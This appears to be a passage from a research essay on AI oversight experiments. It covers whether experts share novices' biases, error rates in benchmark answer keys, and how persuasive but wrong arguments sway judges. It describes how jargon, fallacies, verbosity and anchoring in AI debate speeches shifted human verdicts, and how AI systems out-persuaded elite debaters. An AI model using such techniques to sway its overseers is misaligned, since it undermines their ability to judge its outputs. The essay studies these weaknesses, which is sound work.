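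The explanation for anchoring is also in doubt. Englich's collaborators had proposed that people who consider an anchor recall facts that fit it, then use those facts to make their estimate. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, couldn't reproduce one of the main results behind this proposal. This doesn't show that anchoring is absent.

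Experienced judges also respond to irrelevant events in real courts. In *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) estimated that judges in Cook County, Illinois, gave 13% longer felony sentences after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. The effect was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and severity of charge.

Anchoring becomes a shared error only if the novice and the expert see the same anchor. Suppose an AI system estimates that a software flaw will affect 2% of users, when it will actually affect 20%. A novice overseer who reads this estimate may settle on 4%. An expert who wrote the answer key beforehand would mark the novice wrong, but an expert who scores the novice after reading the AI's estimate might settle on 5% and accept the novice's answer. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the AI's output away from the people who write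 the key.

### Small samples and moral dilemmas

Some errors concern the methods experts use to judge evidence. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman surveyed research psychologists at professional meetings, including a group of mathematical psychologists. One question described an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result, z = 2.23, where z is the size of the result divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. Tversky and Kahneman asked how likely a new group of 10 people was to also give a significant result on a one-tailed test.

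It is reasonable to assume that the true effect is as large as the observed one. Halving the sample then divides the expected z by √2, to 2.23/1.414 = 1.58. The new result is significant only if z is above 1.645, slightly more than the expected value, so the chance is about 47%. The psychologists' median answer was 85%. They expected a small sample to reflect the true effect far more reliably than it does.

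Tversky and Kahneman did not survey laypeople, most of whom wouldn't understand the question. But the survey shows that even specialists trained in statistics still had a strong, mistaken intuition. In an oversight test, an expert with this intuition would accept without scrutiny an AI system's claim that a small experiment is likely to replicate.

Philosophers are a natural test of expert moral judgement, since they spend years thinking about consistency between cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics moral dilemmas in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. In one version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only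 by pushing a man in front of it. Seeing one version first changed how people judged the other, and philosophers were no less affected than the other groups. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), adding a framing problem about a disease that described outcomes as either lives saved or deaths. Philosophers were as susceptible to order and framing as academics in other fields. Making participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't help, and neither did expertise on the specific issue.

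An order effect isn't always a mistake, because someone can learn something from one case that bears on the next. But a person with a settled view on the trolley problem shouldn't have much to learn from seeing it again, and participants who reported such a view were affected by order just as much.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested ethicists and laypeople on five well-known biases. The ethicists fell for some of them but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. So ethical training may give modest protection against some biases, although not reliably against the ones Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested.

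### The hot hand

Basketball fans and players often believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to make the next shot. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985). They examined professional teams' records and had college players take about 100 shots each. For each college player, they compared the share of shots made after a run of hits with the share made after a run of misses. On average they found no reliable difference, and they concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. People expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, so ordinary streaks look like evidence of a hot hand.

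The "hot hand fallacy" became a standard example of how the public misunderstands chance. But Miller and Sanjurjo showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018) that the comparison was biased against finding a hot hand. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to see the problem. There are eight possible sequences, all equally likely, and for each one we can work out what share of the flips that come straight after a head are also heads:

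| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| TTH | 0 | none | undefined |
| TTT | 0 | none | undefined |

The average of the six defined shares is (1 + ½ + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Most people expect 50%, because each flip is independent of the one before. The coin is still fair, and exactly four of the eight flips that follow a head in the whole table are heads. The average of the shares is lower because it weights every sequence equally, and heads that follow heads are concentrated in a few sequences. HHH contains two of the four but counts no more than HTT, which contains none.

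The same thing happens with basketball shots when a researcher calculates each player's share of hits after a streak and then averages over players. For a fair coin flipped 100 times, the average share of heads after three heads in a row is about 46%. By symmetry, the average share of heads after three tails in a row is about 54%. So if players hit half their shots and had no hot hand, the method would make them look about eight percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. A finding of no difference would therefore be evidence that players shoot better after a run of hits. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the data from the original study supported the hot hand.

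The mistake went uncorrected for 33 years in a study that many psychologists and economists knew and taught. Anyone could have found it by simulating coin flips on a computer and applying the study's method to the results. Tversky, one of the study's three authors, had already helped show that experts have poor intuitions about small samples.

The fans were closer to the truth than the experts about whether the hot hand exists, though the correction doesn't show that they judge its size well. So the typical novice did not share this error, which expert training had created and teaching passed on. In an oversight test before 2018, a fan who approved an AI system's claim that the hot hand is real would probably have lost a point, while a psychology student who had learned about the fallacy in class would have gained one for rejecting it.

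### When expertise removes a bias

Expertise seems to remove some other biases. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) studied the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. At a market for sports memorabilia, List gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. Without the bias, about half of them should want to swap. Inexperienced participants mostly kept what they had, but dealers and other experienced traders swapped close to half the time.

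Perhaps people who don't get attached to objects are more likely to become dealers. List ran a further test to separate this from the effect of experience, and concluded that market experience played a significant role. A dealer who refuses good swaps sees the loss within days or weeks, and can make hundreds of trades a year.

Weather forecasters get similar feedback, since they make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether it rained. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler found that professional forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained.

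Familiarity can also weaken anchoring. *What have I just done?* describes a study by Mussweiler and Englich of Germans estimating prices when the euro replaced the mark. Before the change, anchors affected their estimates more in euros than in marks. Several months later, anchors affected their estimates more in marks. By then people had been paying in euros every day, and their knowledge of the mark was apparently already fading. If that's right, experts who stop practising may lose their protection against anchoring fairly quickly.

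Estate agents also have some protection against overly precise anchors. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* notes that more precise prices anchor amateurs more strongly, but that a highly precise price, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts.

Kahneman had spent much of his career on biases, and Gary Klein had studied the good intuitions of firefighters and other professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough to have cues worth learning and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Judges don't get that feedback on their sentences, since nothing that happens later shows that seven months was two months too many. Philosophers judging trolley cases get even less feedback. Estate agents do see sale prices, but a sale can take months,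 and the final price may depend on the listing price.

Overseers of AI learn about their mistakes much sooner on some tasks than on others. A programmer who approves faulty code will often find out when the program crashes, so we might expect experienced programmers to lose many of the errors that beginners make. Someone who approves a flawed argument about whether a future model will be safe may get no feedback for years, so I expect experts and novices to share more errors on such questions.

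A little feedback may not be enough. Bowman and colleagues' participants barely improved despite seeing the correct answers as they went, whereas traders and forecasters had years of practice.

It's also unclear how far the laboratory results apply to judging AI output. In nearly all of these experiments, participants gave a number, a verdict or a choice between two options, while overseers often have to evaluate long written answers. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) notes that researchers have rarely applied the literature on biases to open-ended text.

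The ratio in the table below is the size of the experts' bias divided by the size of the novices', so 1 means expertise made no difference and 0 means it removed the bias. Only the two house-price experiments give the figures for both groups needed to calculate an exact ratio.

| Bias | Novices | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a listing price (1987) | Business students: index 48% | Estate agents: index 41% | 0.85 |
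| Anchoring on a listing price (newer study) | Undergraduates: index 86% | Estate agents: index 67% | 0.78 |
| Anchoring on a sentencing demand | Junior lawyers: as biased as judges | Experienced judges: index about 36% in one experiment | About 1 |
| Purpose-based explanations under time pressure | College students: accept the most | Physical scientists: accept fewer, but more when hurried | Below 1, no figure |
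| Delay on counterintuitive science | Students: slower and less accurate | Professional scientists: still slower | No figure |
| Trust in small samples | Not tested | Research psychologists: median 85%, against about 47% | None |
| Order and framing in moral dilemmas | Other academics: clear effects | Philosophers: effects no smaller | About 1 |
| Reluctance to swap an object | Inexperienced traders: strong | Dealers: little or none | Near 0 |
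| Denying the hot hand | Fans: mostly believed in it | Researchers: denied it for 33 years | None, as the error began with experts |

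## How often are experts wrong on the questions used as tests?

Experiments on bias show that experts can be biased in the same direction as laypeople, but they don't show how often answer keys are wrong. Measuring that requires checking a test question by question. Since 2024, several teams have done this with well-known AI benchmarks and reported flaws in 6% to more than 40% of the questions.

Much of the spread in reported error rates comes from what the studies counted as errors. An answer key can be wrong because an expert believed something false or made a slip, because someone miscopied a right answer, because the question has no single answer, or because the program that marks the answers is broken. Of these, only a false belief is likely to turn up in novice overseers as well.

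### A benchmark copied from the internet

MMLU, the benchmark that Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching, covers 57 subjects. Its makers collected the questions from free online sources with the help of students. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts review 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. The experts first checked whether each question and its options were clear. If so, they worked out the answer and recorded whether no option was right, several were right, or the answer key gave the wrong option. They also traced questions to their sources where they could.

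More than 9% of the sampled MMLU questions contained errors. The sample gave every subject equal weight, so Gema and colleagues adjusted for subject size and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

Virology was the worst subject: 57% of its questions had flaws, and about a third had a wrong answer key. Many of the wrong keys are on easy questions, such as which option describes a pandemic, so the mistakes probably happened when someone extracted the questions from a textbook. In college chemistry, part of the text of some multi-line questions became option A, and the last option was lost. One formal logic key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which any logician would recognize as the same formula.

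Other questions can't be marked. One in econometrics refers to "equation 16" without printing it, and the law questions assume American law without mentioning it. Two reputable sources gave conflicting answers to a question about how corrupt political parties seemed in Ethiopia in 2013.

So experts' false beliefs probably account for much less than 6.49% of MMLU, at least among the errors these checkers could see. But checking a question against its source can catch copying errors, not errors in the source itself. Most of the psychology textbooks that Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues examined explained statistical significance wrongly, and a question that faithfully copied one of those explanations would pass the check.

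The checkers also disagreed with each other about what counts as an error. Three of them marked the same questions in five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question had an error was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.64 in human sexuality.

### Exams that experts wrote

Humanity's Last Exam is a better place to look for experts' own mistakes, since specialists contributed its 2,500 questions. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. An AI agent searched the published literature for evidence on each answer, and independent specialists helped check the answers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of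 the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how the question was interpreted. The Decoder, in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, put the contradicted share at 29% and described those answers as incorrect or misleading.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the exam makers' own audits, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25%, close to what FutureHouse found, if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. The exam's reviewers had spent about five minutes on each question, a short time for questions meant to defeat the best AI models.

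The way the makers chose questions also helps explain the high rate. They kept only questions that the leading models failed, and a model is nearly always marked wrong on a question whose key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong key. Forty of those keys are mistakes that only the question's author made, and the other ten reflect a misconception that is common among experts. The models answer 80% of the 950 questions with correct keys correctly, so 190 of those stay in. All 40 questions with one-off mistakes stay in, because no model makes the same mistake. But the models learned the common misconception from human writing and match the wrong key on eight of those ten questions, so only two stay in. The finished exam has 42 wrong keys among 232 questions, an error rate of 18% instead of 5%.

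This filter concentrates the errors that matter least to a sandwiching test. In the example, misconceptions fell from a fifth of the wrong answer keys to about a twentieth. So we can't use an error rate of 18% or 29% on Humanity's Last Exam to estimate how often experts are wrong in general, let alone how often they make the same mistake.

A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, combined outside specialists, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final decision by in-house experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved, mostly for lack of the right expertise or an agreed convention. Some of the revised questions had a fault only in the explanation that comes with the answer, so not all of them had wrong answers. Among the faults in the answers themselves,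 between 69% and 97%, depending on the subject, were incorrect answers rather than problems with formatting or completeness.

The seven models in the main comparison scored about 8 to 12 points higher on the revised exam but ranked in the same order. Some gaps between models changed a lot, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on the original exam and 2.4 points behind on the revised one.

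The rise in scores is weaker evidence for the revisions than Zhai and colleagues suggest. Models helped identify the suspect questions and propose repairs, so we should expect models' answers to agree with the revisions.

One of their corrections is also debatable. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by letting a smaller "draft" model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. The question was what acceptance rate to expect if, as a check, the same model is used as both draft and main model. The original answer was slightly below 1, because the two roles run through different routines on the chip and produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who had run the check might well prefer the original. An audit can therefore replace a specialist's practical knowledge with the textbook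 answer, adding an error to the key that most people in the field would approve.

Mathematics should be the easiest case, since a proof or a calculation can settle most disputes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research institute. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the institute believed that most of the flags were valid. It released a corrected version the next month after a human review. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which means that expert vetting had missed faults in 42% of the original 350. The changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly stated problems, so it isn't clear how many of these faults were mistakes in mathematics.

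### Faulty automatic tests

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark in which a model has to fix a fault in real software, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The auditors found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned. Even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

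Faults like these are weak evidence of what programmers believe. The person who wrote the test may agree that another fix would work but not have thought of it at the time. An overseer who approves a correct fix that the test rejects loses a point, so the fault lowers the scores of good overseers rather than rewarding them for agreeing with an expert's mistake.

OpenAI's auditors looked only at problems that models had failed. They could find tests that reject good code, but had little chance of finding tests that accept bad code, because those would belong to problems that models appeared to solve. FutureHouse checked every question in its sample, whether or not a model had matched the answer key, which makes its audit slower but fairer.

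| Test | Who checked it and how | Result | What the figure mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14 experts, 5,700 questions, using original sources where possible | 6.49% flawed (estimate) | Copying errors, unclear questions, wrong answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | FutureHouse's AI agent and specialists, 321 questions, using published research | 29–30% contradicted | Wrong or misleading answers |
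| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert reviewers for Phan and colleagues | 15.4% disputed | Wrong answers, differences of opinion |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Outside experts, AI models and in-house experts for Zhai and colleagues | 27% passed, 46% revised, 28% unresolved | Wrong answers, unclear questions, faulty explanations |
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review, then people, 350 problems | 42% corrected or deleted | Wrong answers, possibly badly stated problems |
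| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, 138 problems that models often failed | At least 59.4% flawed | Faulty automatic tests |

### What 6.49% means for a gain of a few points

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, pooling the votes of four people who used the assistant raised their MMLU score by 2.6 points. On 100 questions, that is two or three more correct answers, and at the average rate six or seven of those questions would be flawed.

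How much this matters depends on the kind of flaw. A 1,000-question version of the test would have 65 flawed questions. If all 65 had a wrong answer key because of random copying slips, the measured difference between two methods would shrink by only about 9%. A true gain of about 2.8 points would show up as 2.6, which is too small a change to worry about.

But the whole gain could come from a belief that one group is more likely to hold. If two groups did equally well on the 935 sound questions, one could still score that much higher by matching the wrong key on 26 more of the remaining 65 than the other did.

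To be sure that a difference is real whatever the pattern of errors, the gap must be more than twice the share of wrong answer keys, or about 13 points here. The 18-point gain from giving a person the assistant is well above that. The ten-point lead over the assistant's best result without a person is below it, but wrong keys could explain the whole lead only if the two methods disagreed on nearly all of them, which is very unlikely.

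The errors may favour people who use an assistant. Gema and colleagues compared models' scores on flawed and sound questions. Models usually did worse on the flawed ones, as they should, but in professional law and formal logic they did as well or better. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had seen these questions in training and memorised the answer key. A person who consults such a model may pick up a memorised wrong answer and gain a point for it, while an unaided person has no way to learn it. Some flawed questions are only badly worded and have a correct key, so matching the key does not always suggest memorisation.

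Error rates also vary widely between subjects. More than half of the virology questions are flawed, so even a 20-point gain in a sandwiching experiment that used only those questions would be hard to interpret. The model Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions and joint first on the sound ones.

### Planting errors and counting the catches

An audit finds errors without showing how many it missed. If researchers put the errors in themselves, they know how many there are.

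The BMJ, a British medical journal, has tested its own peer reviewers by planting errors in papers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it out for review. The typical reviewer commented on only a small part of the weaknesses. Schroter and colleagues repeated the exercise with several altered papers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). Reviewers again missed most of the major errors, and a training course made little difference.

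These reviewers would have recognised most of the planted errors if someone had pointed them out, so they probably overlooked them rather than sharing a misconception. Adding reviewers can help catch overlooked errors, but not errors that come from a shared misconception. If each reviewer independently had a one in four chance of noticing a particular flaw, all ten members of a panel would miss it about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

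McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar experiment on programmers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. A model trained to criticise code caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model wrote more thorough reviews than people alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than the model alone. The models and bugs are old now, but the result was an early sign that a skilled reviewer finding no bugs is poor evidence that the code has none.

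*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI experiment that gives a rough idea of how many flaws people miss. Saunders and colleagues showed people summaries of texts, and those who also saw a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who did not. If the unaided group found 100 flaws and the helped group found 150, the unaided group missed at least 50 of the 150, or a third. The share is higher if the helped group also missed some.

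### A dataset of annotated flaws

A test that only records whether an overseer accepted or rejected an answer doesn't show whether the overseer had a good reason. An overseer might reject a faulty proof because of its untidy notation. *FindTheFlaws* is a group of five datasets that lets researchers check the reason too. Each item has a question and a long solution, and experts have marked the solution as correct or explained what is wrong with it.

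Experts wrote the flawed solutions for a set of very hard science questions. A model wrote both the correct and the flawed solutions for a set that requires applying mathematical and scientific theorems. The medical set uses exam questions chosen because they were difficult for models, and experts annotated model-written solutions to them. Another set contains arguments for and against computer programs. The last set covers law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar, and experts judged each sentence of its solutions separately.

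Researchers can use this material to ask an overseer whether a solution is correct or flawed, and then what the flaw is. One subset of the programming data contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason, so an overseer who checks only the verdict would pass all of them.

Recchia and colleagues also report how many items their expert annotators considered reliable, meaning that the question and its options were unambiguous and ready to use. The annotators accepted all 190 theorem items but set aside 97 of the 319 medical items (30%) and 72 of the 192 Lojban items (38%). As with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing questions because models struggle with them may have brought in more bad ones.

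The annotations have the same weakness as any other answer key. On the medical questions, only the main annotator's description of the error counts, even if several experts described it, so an overseer gets no credit for finding a real flaw that this annotator missed. Some of the "expert baselines" also aren't human. For the hard science and theorem questions, the baseline is how often OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the solution authors about where the first error was, after it had seen the labelled solutions. This is a fair check that the labels make sense, but it doesn't measure how well an expert would find the errors unaided.

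### Errors that the auditors share

The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake can also estimate how many wrong answer keys two independent auditors have missed. Ecologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have tags. Suppose the first auditor finds 50 wrong keys, the second finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second auditor found 20 of the first auditor's 50, or 40%. If the second auditor found 40% of all the wrong keys, there are 100 in total. Together the auditors found 70, so they missed about 30.

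This is a useful correction for oversights, and the audits above would be more informative if they had included it. It assumes that every wrong key has some chance of being caught, and that one auditor missing a key doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. Suppose the test contains another 40 wrong keys that follow a misconception both auditors hold. Neither list will include any of them, so the estimate will still be 100 when the true number is 140.

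Tests that use planted errors have the same limit. A researcher can plant a bad randomisation procedure or a bug and measure how often experts catch it, but can't plant a mistake that they also believe is true.

FrontierMath shows that an auditor with different habits of thought can turn some shared errors into correctable ones. Each of those 147 problems had been accepted by its author and the experts who vetted it, so for practical purposes the errors were shared. They came to light when an AI system flagged many of them and people rechecked the problems. The 42% counts only the problems in which the AI system and the human reviewers recognised an error.

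## Do persuasive but wrong arguments work on experts?

An AI system usually gives an overseer reasons along with its answer, and these can persuade a reader in two ways. If a chatbot claims that a drug prevents strokes, one reader might believe it because the reply describes a large randomised trial, which is evidence about the drug. Another might believe it because the reply is long, sounds certain, uses medical terms and contains a formula. Those features are not evidence of whether the drug works, and neither is the order in which a reader sees the arguments for and against it.

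A wrong argument can mislead people through its content if it relies on something false that they already believe, such as a wrong idea of what a confidence interval means. It can also mislead through its presentation if they can't check the content and judge by appearances. Appearances are often a sensible guide, since people who know a subject tend to use its vocabulary and have more to say about it, but a language model can write long, technical, confident prose in support of almost anything.

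In an oversight test, a wrong argument leads to a shared error only if its prose persuades both the overseer and the expert who does the scoring.

### Experts outside their own field

The best-known experiment on this is the "Dr Fox" lecture. According to Learning Spy's *What Dr Fox teaches us about the importance of subject knowledge* (2016), psychologists and psychiatrists attended a lecture in 1970 on mathematical game theory and the education of physicians. The speaker, introduced as Dr Myron L. Fox, was an actor who knew nothing about game theory. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, who ran the experiment and published it in 1973, proposed that an entertaining speaker can seduce an audience into believing it has learned something.

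The audience had doctorates, but not in game theory, so they were novices on this subject. The lecture shows at most that highly educated people can enjoy nonsense about a field they don't know.

High ratings of the original Doctor Fox lecture may not show that the audience believed it. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists one replication, by Peer and Babad, with a mixed outcome. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) reports that students in every sample enjoyed the entertaining lecture but did not think they had learned from it. This matters for how researchers ask for judgements, because someone who rates a chatbot's reply out of ten may partly be rating how pleasant it was to read, and might answer differently if asked whether its claims are true.

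*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested experts on their own subject. Naive adults, students on a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts were given short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with a good or bad explanation. Half of the good explanations and half of the bad ones also contained irrelevant neuroscience. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, the good explanations gave a mechanism and the bad ones repeated the finding in other words. For instance, a bad explanation of why people forget names might be that names are hard to remember.

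*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) summarizes a study in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but no more satisfying, or even less satisfying, to neuroscience experts.

It's less clear what persuaded the non-experts. The Psychologist points out that the extra material may have hidden the circular reasoning, in which case any padding might have done the same. Length may also matter. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found, in a study of 322 people, that readers were more satisfied by longer explanations. If padding persuades people, an expert's knowledge of the brain would help less than a habit of reducing an explanation to its one claim.

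Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that formulas impress people who can't read them. He recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market and asked them to rate the research in two abstracts from 0 to 100. The abstracts came from good journals, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Each participant saw one of the two with an added final sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

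The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The intervals in this table follow from the averages and standard deviations that Eriksson reports:

| Field of degree | People | Extra points for the abstract with the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
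| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The equation did not sway people with degrees in maths, science or technology. Eriksson's abstract also lists medicine among the fields that showed no effect, but the 16 people with degrees in medicine are too few to tell, because the interval for their result includes both zero and the figure for the humanities.

Experience reading research did not help. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson thinks mathematical skill probably protected the scientists, though the experiment didn't test this and the scientists may differ from the other participants in other ways.

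The abstracts were about anthropology and sociology, so the people most likely to be experts in those subjects were in the group that the equation impressed. Sociologists would normally write the answer key for a sociology test. If an AI system added a meaningless mathematical model to an otherwise ordinary summary, the sociologist and the student might both rate the summary more highly, and the student's judgment would be marked correct because it matched the sociologist's.

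The equation didn't impress the scientists, but on average they took off only 1.3 points for it, which is indistinguishable from zero. A reader who noticed that it had nothing to do with the study should have marked the abstract down. Perhaps the scientists assumed that the full paper would explain the symbols. An expert who isn't impressed by nonsense but doesn't mark it down will still approve the same answer as a novice who is impressed.

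### AI-written debates about detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how persuasive style affects people judging debates between AI systems. The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect chosen because many readers had thought them guilty. The debaters took turns describing the case, arguing and rebutting each other. They could interpret the evidence freely but not invent any.

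The team then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways:

- Anchoring: the debater builds its later arguments around facts from its own opening.
- Fallacies: the debater uses a faulty form of reasoning, such as presenting two options as the only ones.
- Jargon: the debater uses legal, forensic or professional-sounding terms that add nothing.
- Verbosity: the debater uses many more words, and one extra supporting reason.

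Each of the four methods appeared in two versions on each side of each of the four stories. With one unaltered debate per story, this gives 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate presentation from content, because the verbose versions add an extra reason and a fallacy is a fault of content, but it does hold the facts of the case fixed.

Liu and colleagues paid 400 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to judge one debate each, with a small bonus for identifying the culprit. They excluded 31 for failing a check on the story or reading implausibly fast, which left 369. These people had not read the stories and relied on the debaters for the facts. The share who sided with the first speaker was as follows:

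| Debate | People | Sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side altered | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker altered | 149 | 49.7% |

Altering a side's arguments shifted results towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the 17.2-point gap between the condition where the first speaker's arguments were altered and the one where its opponent's were, because the gap includes both the first speaker's gain in one condition and its loss in the other.

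The unaltered debates don't fit this pattern well. About 58% of people should have sided with the first speaker, halfway between the other two rows, but 70.8% did. Taken at face value, this means that altering the first speaker's arguments did not help it, and the whole effect came from the second speaker. With 72 people, the margin of error is about ten points, so chance may explain much of the gap.

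Each of the four methods moved judgements towards the altered side, by between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none of these shifts was statistically significant alone. Only 72 to 76 people saw each method, and Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether some worked better than others. So there's reasonable evidence that the manipulations work overall, but not that any particular one does, such as jargon or length.

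The size of the effect also depends on how the team selected the debates. Six AI models judged every altered debate before any person did. The team kept a debate only if the change had moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it, and otherwise generated a new one. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of arguments that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon might have less effect. This selection is realistic if the worry is about a system that searches for whatever persuades its judge.

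The other debater also had no chance to object to the manipulation, because its speeches responded to a fixed outline of its opponent's case and stayed the same when the opponent's speeches changed. In a free debate, it could have pointed out that its opponent was offering a false choice. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how well persuasive style works when nobody calls attention to it.

They also report that people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the correct side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may exist because the second pair was harder, not because of the order. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the team analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second.

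After giving their verdict, 55% of people who had read an altered debate said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% could say which side was biased. These people had agreed with that side less often than the rest (48% against 63%), but they may have called it biased because they had already rejected it. They were no better than the rest at identifying the culprit.

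Participants who claimed relevant experience did no better either, even if they had judged debates or knew about the particular manipulation. Those who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity, though this is one comparison among many and barely significant. People who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. But familiarity with detective stories isn't the expertise an answer key relies on, and the study included no judges who knew the cases well.

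Overall, people were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and people who are nearly guessing are easy to sway. Liu and colleagues' statistical model estimates the push towards the altered side at 0.366 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing it), which would raise a judge's chance of choosing that side from 50% to 59%. The same push against an expert who is normally right 95% of the time would reduce that to 93%. But on a question that splits experts evenly, it would move an expert as far as it moved these judges. Nobody knows whether experts would feel the same push, but if they do, it will matter most on the fuzzy questions that sandwiching was meant for.

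### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations. The experts did the persuading. Online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with either a person or an AI system.

The human persuaders included ordinary participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. Compared with people who had chatted about something non-political, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. The debaters were still less persuasive after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them.

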